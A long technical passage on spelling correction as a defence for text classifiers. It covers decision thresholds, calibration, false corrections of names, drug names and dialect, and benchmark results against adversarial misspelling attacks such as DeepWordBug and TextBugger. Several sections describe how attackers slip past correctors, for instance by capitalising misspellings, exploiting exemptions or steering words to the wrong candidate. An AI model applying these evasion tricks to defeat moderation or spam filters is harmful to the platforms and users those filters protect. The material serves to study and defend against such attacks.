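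The default cut-off in difflib is 0.6, the documentation's rule of thumb for a close match. It is low enough for "cot" to replace "cat" if "cat" is missing from the word list. It also allows "greed" as a replacement for "great", since the two words share three of five letters and score exactly 0.6.

A similarity score measures how alike two strings are, not whether the first is a mistake. In two examples from the documentation, the word list contains only the keywords of the Python language. The closest match for "accept" is "except", with a score of 0.67, and the closest match for "wheel" is "while", with a score of 0.60. "Accept" and "wheel" are spelled correctly but missing from the list, so replacing them would introduce errors.

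The order of the strings can also affect the score. Peters gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other. A builder who calls the scoring function directly should always pass the observed word in the same position, or the same pair may meet the threshold in one order and miss it in the other.

### The margin over the runner-up

A corrector can also require the best candidate to outscore the second-best by a certain factor. For "acress", "across" leads "actress" by a factor of only 1.04, so a required factor of 2 would block the replacement. With the invented counts for "a baed film", "bad" leads "based" by a factor of more than 600, so the corrector would replace "baed" with "bad".

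The margin between the best candidate and the runner-up can be based on word frequency alone or on a score that also includes the typing error and the surrounding words. Either way, it concerns only r, the choice between candidates. A surname with only one dictionary word within the edit-distance limit has no runner-up, so it passes any margin test, however likely it is that the writer spelled the name correctly.

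### What common libraries do by default

A builder who uses a library without changing its settings accepts someone else's threshold, or none.

| Library | Default limit | Result for an unknown word |
|---|---|---|
| difflib | Similarity of at least 0.6 | Up to three matches, best first, or an empty list |
| pyspellchecker | Edit distance of at most 2 | The most frequent candidate, or nothing if there is none |
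| TextBlob | No confidence cut-off for single words | The candidate with the highest confidence |

According to its documentation, pyspellchecker allows a maximum distance of only 1 or 2, and uses 2 for any other value. It has no minimum score. When the correction function finds no candidate, it returns None, Python's empty value. The surrounding program must then put the original word back, or the word will disappear from the text.

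TextBlob's *API Reference* describes a correction method that returns the word with the highest confidence and has no setting for minimum confidence. A builder who wants a minimum must request the full list of candidates and apply the cut-off separately. With SymSpell, the builder has to choose the maximum edit distance when creating the deletion index. An index that stores deletions of up to two letters may miss words three edits away.

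### What TextBlob's confidence measures

In TextBlob's *Tutorial*, the corrector returns "fallibility" for the misspelling "falibility" with a confidence of 1.0. This score means that TextBlob found only one candidate. It can't mean that the correction is certain, because the same page gives the corrector's accuracy as about 70 percent.

With several candidates, the confidence values divide 1.0 between them. Hyperskill's *Spelling Correction* prints the values for "acress", shown here beside each word's share of the noisy-channel score from the earlier example:

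| Candidate | TextBlob confidence | Share of noisy-channel score |
|---|---|---|
| across | 0.685 | 0.37 |
| access | 0.173 | 0.002 |
| acres | 0.111 | 0.28 |
| actress | 0.022 | 0.35 |
| caress | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The TextBlob values exactly match word counts of 222, 56, 36, 7 and 3, each divided by their total of 324. They are shares of word frequency and don't account for which typing error is more likely, so "actress", the intended word, gets 2 percent from TextBlob and 35 percent from the noisy-channel model.

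An example from IBKR Campus, an education site for investors, has the same pattern. For "personell", TextBlob gives "personal" a confidence of 0.65 and "personnel" 0.014. Even "peroneal", an anatomical term for part of the lower leg, scores higher than "personnel", at 0.064. All three words are two edits from "personell", so TextBlob ranks them by frequency alone. With a threshold of 0.6, it would change "personell department" to "personal department".

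A candidate's share of frequency could at best estimate r. It can't estimate p, because the candidates' shares add up to 1, which leaves no probability that the original word is right. If "Majorca" is the only candidate for "Mallorca", its confidence is 1.0 whether 1% or 99% of such words are typos. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would still allow this false correction. It would block corrections only for words with several plausible candidates, and many of those words are typos.

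Version 0.6.1 of pyspellchecker addressed a similar confusion by renaming the function "word_probability" to "word_usage_frequency", because the old name suggested "a true probability". The newer documentation still describes the result as the probability that the word is correct, although the function only divides the word's count by the total count.

### When a replacement is worth the risk

Even an accurate value of p does not settle whether to replace a word, because right and wrong replacements have different consequences. Let G be the gain from a right replacement and L the loss from a wrong one, both compared with leaving the word alone. The expected benefit of replacing the word is

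pG − (1 − p)L

The corrector should replace the word only if this is positive. Rearranging gives pG + pL > L, and therefore

p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong replacement does three times as much harm as a right one does good, then L = 3G and the threshold is 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 if L = G and 0.95 if L = 19G.

The same reasoning gives a value for θ in Jurafsky and Martin's rule. The condition can be rearranged as p/(1 − p) > L/G. When the only possibilities are one candidate and the word as typed, the left side is P(w | x)/P(x | x), so θ should be log(L/G). For L = 3G, this is about 1.1 using natural logarithms. A builder who doubts the model's probabilities may want a higher value.

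A single L treats false corrections and wrong repairs as equally harmful, but a wrong repair changes a word that was already damaged, so there may be less to lose. With f as the probability of a false correction, w as the probability of a wrong repair, and separate losses for each, the rule becomes:

pG > f × L(false) + w × L(wrong)

For replacing "acress" with "across", p is 0.37, w is 0.63 and f is close to zero. If a wrong repair loses half as much as a right one gains, the expected gain is 0.37G and the expected loss is 0.315G, so the replacement is just worth making. For "Mallorca", f is 0.95, and no plausible loss is small enough to justify the change.

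These values depend on the downstream model. A word-level classifier would have discarded "acress" anyway, so a wrong repair may do little harm unless the new word points to the wrong label. A large language model can often work out what a misspelled word means, as the modest losses in Zhu and colleagues' test suggest. The threshold should be higher for such a model, because G is small for most typos and replacing a readable misspelling with the wrong word may cause an error that the typo would not have.

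How the output is used matters even more. A moderation filter can correct a private copy of a post, check it for abuse and publish the original. Most false corrections then have no visible effect, while a correct one may expose a disguised slur. If the loss L from a false correction is half the gain G from a correct one, the threshold is 1/3. A false correction can still do harm if it turns an innocent surname into a slur and the filter blocks the post.

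On a medical form, the corrected word may enter a patient's record. Prednisone and prednisolone are different steroids whose names are two edits apart. If the dictionary contains only "prednisone", a corrector with a limit of two edits can change "prednisolone" to "prednisone". The two names have a difflib score of 0.91, so a cut-off of 0.9 would allow the change. For such a form, a builder might set L at 19 times G or more, or forbid automatic changes to drug names.

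### Calibration on held-out text

The decision rule needs a probability, but most correctors produce a similarity, a frequency share or some other score. Calibration measures how often replacements with a given score are right. It requires held-out text, which the builder did not use to create the corrector, and the words the writers intended.

The builder runs the corrector on this text without letting it change anything. For each suspect, the program records the best candidate, its score and whether the candidate is the intended word. The builder then groups the suspects by score and calculates the share of right candidates in each group. This share is an estimate of p. Here is an invented example with 1,000 suspects:

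| Score | Suspects | Right candidate | Wrong candidate for a typo | Word was right as typed | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 90 | 50 | 60 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 170 | 25 | 55 | 0.68 |
| Above 0.9 | 350 | 280 | 10 | 60 | 0.80 |

If L = 3G, p has to exceed 0.75, so the corrector should act only on scores above 0.9. That gives 280 right replacements and 70 wrong ones, for a net benefit of 280G − 210G = 70G. Lowering the cut-off to 0.7 adds 170 right replacements and 80 wrong ones, for a net loss of 70G, which cancels the benefit.

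The choice of held-out text can bias this estimate. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers usually evaluate spelling correctors on lists of known errors, which contain no correctly spelled unknown words and so can be used to measure r but not p. In the example, removing the words that were right as typed would raise the estimate for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 from 0.68 to 0.87. The builder would then lower the cut-off and lose the benefit. Running text avoids this error because it contains names, jargon and typos in their natural proportions. It should resemble the text the system will receive, because the proportion of typos among unknown words varies.

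A small sample can also make the choice of threshold unreliable. With 350 suspects, an observed share of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.04, just small enough to separate it from the required 0.75. With 50 suspects, the margin is about 0.11, too wide to support the choice. A builder with little data should use fewer groups or a more cautious cut-off, then test the chosen value on text that was not used to choose it.

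Calibration on ordinary text doesn't carry over to attacks. An attacker makes corrupted words more common, which raises q, but also looks for misspellings that lead to the wrong candidate, which lowers r. The share of correct replacements at a given score could therefore rise or fall.

### UMPS and the Jaro-Winkler score

UMPS, a defence by Ge and colleagues, corrects spelling without a threshold. Its name stands for "Uncovering the Mask" and "Perplexity-guided Sampling", and the first part is the spelling corrector. It masks each word that is missing from the vocabulary of GloVe, a set of word representations. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, then proposes eight words that fit the sentence. UMPS picks the one whose spelling is closest to the masked word, however different the two are.

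This method uses context first and then spelling, whereas a dictionary corrector starts with spelling and may then use context. In one example, the observed word is "flim" and RoBERTa's proposals include "video", "film" and "movie". All three fit the sentence, but only "film" resembles "flim".

UMPS measures this resemblance with the Jaro-Winkler score. The Jaro part compares strings a and b, with lengths |a| and |b|:

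J = (m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m) / 3

Here m is the number of matching letters. Two equal letters match only if their positions are close enough, which for four-letter words means at most one place apart. The term t is half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order. If nothing matches, J is 0. Winkler's addition rewards a shared beginning:

JW = J + 0.1 × ℓ × (1 − J)

The term ℓ is the number of identical letters at the start of both words, up to four. "Flim" and "film" have four matching letters, and two of them are out of order, so m = 4 and t = 1. This gives J = (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.917. The shared initial "f" raises the score to 0.925. "Video" and "movie" have one matching letter and score 0.483. On difflib's scale "flim" and "film" score 0.75, so a cut-off chosen for one measure is not valid for the other.

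Ge and colleagues call the Jaro-Winkler step a constraint, but it only ranks the eight proposals. UMPS picks the proposal with the score nearest to 1, however far from 1 that is. If "film" had not been among the eight, UMPS would have replaced "flim" with a word that barely resembled it. Rare words are especially at risk, because a language model seldom ranks them among its top eight guesses. An unknown actor's name will also become some other word unless RoBERTa proposes the name itself. A minimum score of, say, 0.85 would accept "film" here and reject "video" and "movie".

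On unaltered reviews, UMPS lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 3.3 percentage points across three classifiers and two datasets. The spelling corrector may not account for all of this loss, because the second part of UMPS replaces influential words with synonyms even in unaltered text. In one example, it changed "creative" to "innovative". Against TextBugger, the full system raised the accuracy of a BERT classifier on single sentences from 28.1 to 83.1 percent. The corrector always replaces unknown words, which does little harm in film reviews because one changed name rarely affects whether a review is positive, but would be dangerous on a medical form.

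### What to do below the threshold

When no candidate reaches the threshold, the simplest fallback is to pass the word to the downstream model unchanged. This suits words that are probably right, such as "Mallorca", but it also lets real perturbations through. An attacker can look for misspellings whose best candidate scores just below the threshold.

The corrector can instead replace a misspelling it declines to correct with a neutral token, such as the model's placeholder for unknown words or a common word like "a" that carries little information about the label. Every rejected misspelling of a word then produces the same input, as in a word-level model. But the attacker can still delete a word by misspelling it badly enough. If "never" in "never boring" becomes a neutral token, the praise may turn into criticism. In a prompt to a language model, the lost word could be the subject of the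 question.

A second corrector can handle words that the first one declines to correct. A film-review service might try a small dictionary of film vocabulary first, then a general dictionary or a masked language model. The second corrector needs its own threshold, calibrated on the words that the first one declined. These are harder than average, so the second corrector's accuracy on all typos would overestimate its accuracy on them. Without this threshold, the combined system will replace every suspect word for which the second corrector finds a candidate.

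The last option is to flag the text for review. On a medical form, the software can show the suggested spelling and let the writer accept or reject it, so the software doesn't have to guess. Review is less practical for a busy moderation service. If it receives 10,000 posts a day and flags 2 percent of them, reviewers must check 200 posts, which takes more than three hours at a minute each. An attacker can also flood the queue with nonsense words.

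Pruthi and colleagues tested several fallbacks on text classifiers, but the best choice for a particular word depends on why its score was low. If the word is probably not corrupted, the corrector should leave it unchanged. But "V-i-a-g-r-a" is plainly disguised even when no candidate lies within two edits, and leaving it unchanged would let the disguise work. A neutral token, a second corrector or a reviewer is a better choice in that case. The corrector needs separate estimates of q and r to tell these cases apart, because either could be the cause of a low p.

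## How correction alters harmless text

Most words that reach a corrector are already spelled correctly. How much damage it does to them depends on how rare typos are and how good the corrector is.

When typos are rare, a larger share of the words flagged by the same detector are correct words. For example, a corrector might replace every word flagged by a detector that catches 90 percent of typos but also flags 2 percent of correct words. In a 10,000-word text where 1 percent of the words are typos, it would replace 90 typos and 198 correct words, so only 31 percent of the flags would be right. If 10 percent of the words were typos, it would replace 900 typos and 180 correct words, and 83 percent of the flags would be right.

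Now suppose that 70 percent of the repairs restore the intended word:

| | 1% typos | 10% typos |
|---|---|---|
| Typos restored | 63 | 630 |
| Typos changed to another wrong word | 27 | 270 |
| Typos missed | 10 | 100 |
| Correct words spoiled | 198 | 180 |
| Wrong words before correction | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong words after correction | 235 | 550 |

In the first case, the corrector more than doubles the number of wrong words. If a share t of the words are typos, it fixes 0.63t of all words and spoils 0.02(1 − t). These amounts are equal when t is about 3.1 percent, and below that the corrector adds more errors than it removes.

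Deliberate attacks may be far rarer. Suppose the 10,000 words make up 500 short reviews, and an attacker misspells one word in each of five reviews. Leaving ordinary typos aside, the detector flags four or five attacked words and about 200 harmless ones. A test that attacks every review would not produce this ratio, because it would contain many more attacked words.

### Words that a dictionary mistakes for errors

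The count gives every spoiled word equal weight, but many of them do not change the model's answer. The table gives a constructed example for each main kind of word, assuming that the dictionary lacks the original word and that the corrector picks the replacement shown.

| Kind of word | False correction | Edits | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Jayla → Kayla | 1 | An answer names the wrong person |
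| Brand | Venmo → venom | 1 | A safety filter flags a payment request |
| New coinage | covid → corvid | 1 | A health question becomes one about crows |
| Slang | meh → me | 1 | "The plot was meh" loses its criticism |
| Dialect | dinnae → dinner | 2 | "I dinnae like it" loses its "not" |
| Foreign word | merci → mercy | 1 | A translation question gets the wrong answer |
| Technical term | hypotension → hypertension | 2 | Low blood pressure becomes high |
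| Code | umount → mount | 1 | A command to detach a disk now attaches it |

Replacing "Jayla" with "Kayla" in a review will usually leave a sentiment classifier's label unchanged, but replacing "meh" or "dinnae" can change it. Names matter more in question answering, where the name may be the answer. Correcting regional spellings such as "labour" seldom affects either task, because the replacement means the same thing.

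Some false corrections of names change sentiment. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) describes a corrector that looked for errors among valid words in Wikipedia articles. At one setting, its most common false corrections included "Riddle" to "Middle", "Lucia" to "Lucian" and "Beatty" to "Beauty". In a review of a Warren Beatty film, "Beauty" could look like praise. A name that occurs once in an article tends to occur again, and the corrector may get it wrong every time, so its errors are concentrated in a few texts. It also changed "billion" to "million", an error that is hard to avoid without factual knowledge.

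Correctors can also turn a misspelled rare word into the wrong word. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, a study of online health forums, reports that Google's query suggestions turned "Donesaub", a misspelling of the drug name "Denosumab", into "dinosaur". *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023), which covers Icelandic, reports that subword-based correctors tended to turn a misspelled place name into the name of a different place. Like false corrections of correctly spelled names, these errors occur because the corrector favours words in its dictionary or training data.

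Correcting dialect can remove information even when the replacement is a fair translation. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of a literary character who speaks in dialect. A translator may want to give the character a similar dialect in the other language, but cannot do so if a corrector has already changed the speech to standard spelling.

### What false corrections cost in accuracy

The usual advice is to correct spelling before classifying text. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, acknowledges that correction can introduce new errors but concludes that it generally improves performance. It cites as evidence a 2006 study, published long before the subword models that many systems now use.

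Pruthi and colleagues measured the harm from correction on paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where names matter more than in film reviews. They tested BERT on 200 sentence pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), using their neural word recogniser with two of its fallbacks, passing unknown words through and replacing them with a neutral word such as "a".

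| System | Accuracy without attack | One-character attack | Two-character attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| Unknown words passed through | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Unknown words made neutral | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Replacing unknown words with the neutral word "a" lowered accuracy on clean text by five percentage points, because the recogniser altered some correctly spelled names. If two sentences differ only in which company made a purchase, replacing both names with "a" removes the difference. Passing unknown words through unchanged did not lower accuracy on clean text.

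The five-point drop is a net loss of only ten sentence pairs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the neutral word also did worse than passing words through under the one-character attack, and only one point better under the two-character attack. On these figures, it would give higher overall accuracy only if attackers made two-character edits in more than five-sixths of all texts. In sentiment analysis, the same fallback lowered BERT's accuracy by just two points on clean reviews.

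How much of a text survives correction can also be measured directly. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, made ten increasingly misspelled copies of each text and ran them through several defences. Their fidelity score is the average share of output words that match the clean original. Their robustness score measures how far the outputs agree with each other:

robustness = (n + 1 − u) / n

Here n is the number of outputs and u is the number of distinct outputs. If all the outputs are identical, the score is 1. Even a corrector that turned every word into "a" would score 1, so a high robustness score means little unless fidelity is also high.

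| Defence | Fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encodings | 0.678 | 0.931 |
| Word recogniser with a placeholder for unknown words | 0.863 | 0.811 |
| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 |

Robust encodings, the method of Jones and colleagues, groups similar words and gives every word in a group the same representation. Nguyen and Chen give the example of a sentence about the television host Alex Trebek, who was recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. Robust encodings changed "Trebek" to "think", "host" to "heart", "minor" to "mother" and "Los" to "less". On the same sentence, the word recogniser, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, replaced "Alex", "Trebek", "Jeopardy" and "recovering" with a placeholder.

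FiRo, the corrector that Nguyen and Chen built, keeps more of the text by using a larger vocabulary and a shorter list of options. For each observed word, it considers only the words within one edit, which is always fewer than 100 out of a vocabulary of 100,000. It then chooses among them using a vector (a list of numbers) that combines the word with its two neighbours:

αh(i) + 0.5(1 − α)(h(i − 1) + h(i + 1))

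The term h(i) is the vector for the word at position i, and FiRo learns the weight α during training. FiRo uses only a word's immediate neighbours as context, so a misspelling can't affect the correction of words further away.

On clean text from six classification tasks, BERT did well with FiRo and with the word recogniser when the recogniser passed unknown words through. The differences mattered more in named-entity recognition, where the model has to find the names in a text. Robust encodings and the placeholder both did poorly there because they removed or changed many of the names. Passing unknown words through worked well on clean text, but accuracy fell quickly as misspellings increased.

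A corrector can have high fidelity even if most of its corrections are wrong. On 53,154 samples of real typos from the software site GitHub, FiRo's precision, the share of its corrections that were right, was 0.514. The word recogniser's precision was 0.306 when it passed unknown words through and 0.076 when it replaced them with the placeholder. Nguyen and Chen selected these samples because they contained typos, so precision would probably be lower still in ordinary text, where typos are rarer.

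### Search queries, moderation and medical text

A search query has few words, so one false correction can change the whole request. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a corrector for Chinese queries that considers only replacements that look or sound like the original, and argues that false corrections in query recommendation often do more harm than missed typos. In a live test, overall search volume was 0.122 percent higher with GUIDE than with the site's previous corrector. This favours the more careful corrector, but the test had no group without correction, so it can't show whether correcting queries is better than leaving them alone.

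In content moderation, spelling correction can expose disguised abuse but also create false alarms. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) tested several correctors on 571 tweets before a classifier checked the tweets for racism and sexism. With two standard tools, PyEnchant and Ekphrasis, the classifier found more of the sexist tweets (higher recall), but a smaller share of the tweets it labelled sexist were sexist (lower precision). The F1 score, which combines the two measures, changed little. The paper's own context-based corrector raised F1 by 3.7 points for racist tweets but did not help with sexist ones. The sexist tweets often contained abbreviations that a corrector could mistake for misspellings, and too little context to tell the difference.

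The case for correction is stronger in medical records that contain many typos. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a study in which correction raised the F1 score for finding medical terms in surgical pathology records from 0.60 to 0.85. The review still says that high precision is preferable in medical spelling correction, because false corrections are often undesirable.

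*An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text* describes a method that searched two sets of clinical notes for misspellings of chosen terms. It found 259 real misspellings and 29 false matches. Twelve of the false matches were other words spelled correctly, twelve were misspellings of other words, three were slang and two were nonsense strings. About one match in ten was wrong, even though the method looked only for particular terms instead of checking every word.

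Drug names are harder because new ones keep appearing. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell a misspelled drug name from a correct but unfamiliar one. BERTDrug, their best model on a standard drug list, had an F1 score of 0.859. On unfamiliar names from nursing-home records, its score fell to 0.669, and none of their models scored above 0.696. They deliberately included many rare entries to get enough misspellings, so the share of false alarms could be higher in ordinary records. In a sample of 200 nursing-home entries, GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 general language model, did better on most measures, but not on precision or on leaving correct names alone.

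### Who bears the errors

An average false-correction rate of 2 percent can hide that some people's names are wrongly changed every time. Dyal-Chand (2021), in *Autocorrecting for Whiteness*, used phones, tablets and computers to test 92 baby names that were popular among groups other than white non-Hispanic Americans and absent from the lists of the most popular white names. An iPhone changed "Ayaan" to "Susan" and "Amari" to "amazing". An iPad changed "Journee" to "Journey", and WhatsApp on a Motorola phone changed "Jayla" to "Kayla".

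"Amari" is three edits from "amazing", so a dictionary corrector limited to two edits would not make that change, but it could still make the last two changes. Dyal-Chand describes the tests as qualitative and claims no statistical significance. The tests show that the problem exists on common devices, but they do not measure how much more often it affects one group than another.

The British campaign I Am Not A Typo found that Microsoft's UK English dictionary rejects about 41 percent of the names given to children in England and Wales, according to The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024). For children born in Northern Ireland in 2022, The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) gives 42 percent. A later count in BetaNews' *Don't let your child become a victim of autocorrect* covers names with at least three occurrences and finds 2,227 of 5,672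 girls' names and 2,930 of 6,400 boys' names flagged, or 43 percent overall. These counts weight rare and common names equally. The share of children affected is probably smaller, since dictionaries are more likely to include common names.

A survey by the campaign I Am Not A Typo (2025) found that 41 percent of UK adults had seen autocorrect change or flag their name. On a phone, these users can see the change and undo it. A corrector placed in front of a classifier changes the text after the user has sent it, and nobody sees the altered copy. Someone whose name is changed to another word gets a worse answer or a blocked post, with no sign of the cause.

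### Remedies and the openings they create

The most direct remedy is a list of protected terms, but someone has to keep it up to date. When a Firefox user asked for "TikTok" to be added to the browser's dictionary, which already included "YouTube", someone objected in Mozilla's *Track new words and corrections to en-US dictionary* that company names don't last and suggested personal dictionaries instead.

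If an attacker changes a word into a protected word or a rare dictionary word, the corrector will not undo the change. For example, one keyboard edit turns "boring" into "boeing". If the list protects Boeing, the classifier receives the name of an aircraft maker instead of a criticism. Adding thousands of first names to the list allows more of these substitutions, such as "greta" for "great".

Personal dictionaries reduce the number of words that each user's corrector has to protect from miscorrection. Many phones now learn a name after the user has typed it a few times, but Dyal-Chand points out that this does not help with the first few attempts. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* similarly suggests treating a rare word as more probable if it has appeared recently in the same text. Both methods depend on repetition, so an attacker can get "beuatiful" accepted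 by repeating it.

Another option is to skip capitalised words, which Dyal-Chand recommends as a simple fix for autocorrect. This protects many names without a list, but not names typed in lower case, as they often are in searches and chats. A more serious weakness in a defence is that an attacker can avoid correction by capitalising a misspelled word. A model that converts its input to lower case will read "Beuatiful" exactly as it reads "beuatiful". The attack rules of Pruthi and colleagues do not include changing capitals, so a test under those rules would not reveal this weakness.

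Code needs similar protection. A corrector can skip text inside code markers and any string that contains digits, underscores or unusual capitals. But skipping strings with digits would also leave "v1@gra" uncorrected. A builder can limit this risk by skipping such strings only where users have a reason to write code, such as in a programming assistant, and not in a spam filter.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, such exemptions reduce false flags from 2 to 0.5 percent of correct words and the share of typos caught from 90 to 80 percent. With 1 percent typos, the corrector restores 56 words and spoils about 50. The text ends up with about 94 wrong words, slightly fewer than the 100 it started with and far fewer than the 235 without exemptions. However, an attacker who knows the exemptions can use misspellings that fit them, and the corrector will catch none of these.

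Another approach is to leave the false corrections in place and train the downstream model on corrected text, so that it learns to handle them. If the corrector often turns an actor's name into "middle", the model can learn to ignore "middle" in film reviews. Nguyen and Chen found that this made the models more robust. Robust encodings require this training, since a model trained on ordinary text can't interpret the altered words. With FiRo, training on ordinary text worked almost as well, which helps anyone who can't retrain the model. A model trained on corrected text must be retrained whenever the corrector changes. Training also can't recover information lost in correction. If "umount" is changed to "mount", the model receives the same input for two opposite commands.

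The system can also limit false corrections by running the corrector only when the model's answer is unstable. To check this, it runs the model on the original text and on several slightly changed copies, each missing a different word, for instance. If all the answers agree, it accepts the answer and leaves the text alone. Otherwise it runs the corrector. If 90 percent of harmless texts give stable answers, this avoids most false corrections. But with ten copies, the model has to run eleven times for every text.

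An attack can also produce an answer that is wrong but stable. If "booring" is the only critical word in a review and the model doesn't recognise it, the model will miss the criticism whichever other words are removed. The answers agree, so the system never calls the corrector that would have fixed the word. Unstable answers don't prove an attack either, since a harmless review with mixed opinions may also produce them. The corrector then runs on that review, with the same risk of false corrections as before.

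## Results for text classifiers

Between 2018 and 2020, several studies put a spelling corrector in front of a text classifier and measured how much accuracy it preserved under attack. The classifiers were small neural networks, commercial services and BERT, so the results do not carry over directly to large language models. Only one of these correctors, the Python package autocorrect, relied on edit distance and word frequency alone. The others also used the surrounding words.

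In the two studies from 2018, the attacker targeted an unprotected classifier without seeing the corrector, which was then applied to the finished texts. Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker try each misspelling on the corrector and classifier together, and this kind of attack is much harder to withstand.

### Correcting texts after the attack

The DeepWordBug attack scores each word by its effect on the classifier's prediction, then misspells the highest-scoring words with random letters until it reaches a limit on edits. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) introduced the attack and tested it on a small neural network that sorted news items into four topics. The limit was an edit distance of 30 per item, which is heavy for items averaging about 41 words.

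The corrector was version 0.3.0 of autocorrect. PyPI's *Python 3 Spelling Corrector*, the page for an earlier version, describes the package as an update of Norvig's program. Without an attack or a corrector, the network's accuracy was 88.45 percent.

| Change to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With autocorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 14.77% | 77.34% |
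| One letter substituted | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One letter deleted | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two letters substituted | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25% | 33.67% |

Deletions were harder to repair than insertions, probably because a missing letter leaves more possible corrections. Inserting a "z" turns "team" into "tezam", which resembles few other words. Deleting the "a" gives "tem", which is one edit from "them", "ten" and "term" as well as "team". A program that picks the most common candidate would choose "them". After two deletions per word, accuracy on the corrected texts was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

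The paper does not report accuracy on unaltered news with autocorrect, so how much false corrections reduce accuracy is unknown. It warns that the corrector was slow and that an attacker could exploit it by hiding content in misspellings that it would correct. In a collection of Enron emails, about 70 percent of the words unknown to the model occurred in spam. Misspellings in these emails were evidence of spam, and a corrector would remove that evidence before the filter could use it.

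*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested a stronger attack on commercial services. For each important word, TextBugger tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike or a keyboard neighbour, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the change that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right label. Human readers gave the original label to 94.9 percent of the altered texts and 95.5 percent of the unaltered ones.

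Li and colleagues then passed the altered texts through a context-aware spelling service from Microsoft Azure. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against five toxic-comment detectors.

| Detector | TextBugger | TextBugger after correction | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| IBM | 61.8% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
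| fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 13.9% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% | 79.3% | 35.1% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 30.4% |

Spelling correction reduced TextBugger's success rate by 76 percent for the IBM detector but by only 38 percent for Aylien. On long film reviews, it lowered the attack's success rate from 100 percent to 32.2 percent against Microsoft's sentiment service and to 20.8 percent against Amazon's.

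Results also varied by type of edit. The service repaired fewer than 10 percent of the whole-word replacements, which is unsurprising because most were valid words. In toxic comments aimed at Perspective and Aylien, it repaired fewer than 40 percent of the swaps. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to repair in film reviews, and deleted letters were the easiest in toxic comments. Autocorrect had struggled with deletions, so context may have helped the service repair them, but the texts also differed.

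Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by making more of the changes the service misses. They did not test that attack, so their success rates apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the corrector.

The paper also doesn't report accuracy on unaltered texts with the spelling service switched on, although it does for another defence, retraining the classifier. Without that figure, the attack's success rate can't be converted into accuracy under attack. Perspective alone classified 98.7 percent of unaltered comments correctly. If correction left that figure unchanged, and the success rate counts only comments that Perspective first got right, accuracy under attack would be about 64 percent with correction and 39 percent without. Any false corrections that changed a label would lower the 64 percent.

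### Letting the attacker test the corrector

Pruthi and colleagues ran their main experiments on single sentences from film reviews. BERT correctly classified 90.3 percent of the unaltered sentences. When the attacker could make one edit of any of the four permitted kinds, its accuracy fell to 45.8 percent, and with two edits it fell to 24.6 percent.

Adversarial training, which adds misspelled reviews that fool the current model to its training data, did little to help BERT, raising its accuracy under the one-edit attack only to 47.0 percent. Li and colleagues had found the same defence much more effective, with between 11.0 and 28.0 percent of altered texts still fooling the retrained models. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues tested the retrained models on texts they had already generated, whereas Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker search again after the retraining.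 The lack of a new search also weakens the 2018 results for spelling correction.

Pruthi and colleagues chose an existing spell checker, After the Deadline, which was the best free one they found. It did better than Hunspell, a checker common on Linux, because it took context into account. *The Design of a Proofreading Software Service* (Mudge, 2010) describes After the Deadline as a service in use on the blogging platform WordPress.com. It takes its candidates from the words within two edits and ranks them with a neural network that uses the surrounding words. In its developer's tests on two sets of errors, it put the right word first 94.0 and 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 and 59.7 percent for ranking by frequency and edit distance alone.

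With this checker correcting its input, BERT correctly classified 89.0 percent of unaltered reviews, 67.0 percent of reviews with one edit and 55.0 percent of those with two. This was a large improvement, although the checker was not designed as a defence.

For some other classifiers, the checker lowered scores under attack. When the attacker could add one letter, a word-level network scored 60.0 percent without After the Deadline and 55.6 percent with it. When the attacker could make one edit of any kind, the checker lowered the score of a network that read both words and letters from 56.6 to 48.5 percent.

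The checker probably did harm because it gave the attacker new options. Without it, an attacker can do little to a word-level model except turn "sweet" into the placeholder for unknown words. With it, the attacker can add an "a" to make "sweeat", which is one edit from both "sweet" and "sweat". If the checker picks "sweat", the classifier receives a different word with its own associations. But when the attacker could add two letters, the word-level network did better with the checker (47.5 percent) than without it (43.2 percent).

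### The word recogniser and its fallbacks

The neural word recogniser built by Pruthi and colleagues protected BERT better than After the Deadline did. They trained it to predict the original words in film reviews misspelled with the same four kinds of edit that the attacker would use. This gave it an advantage, since After the Deadline was built for ordinary writing.

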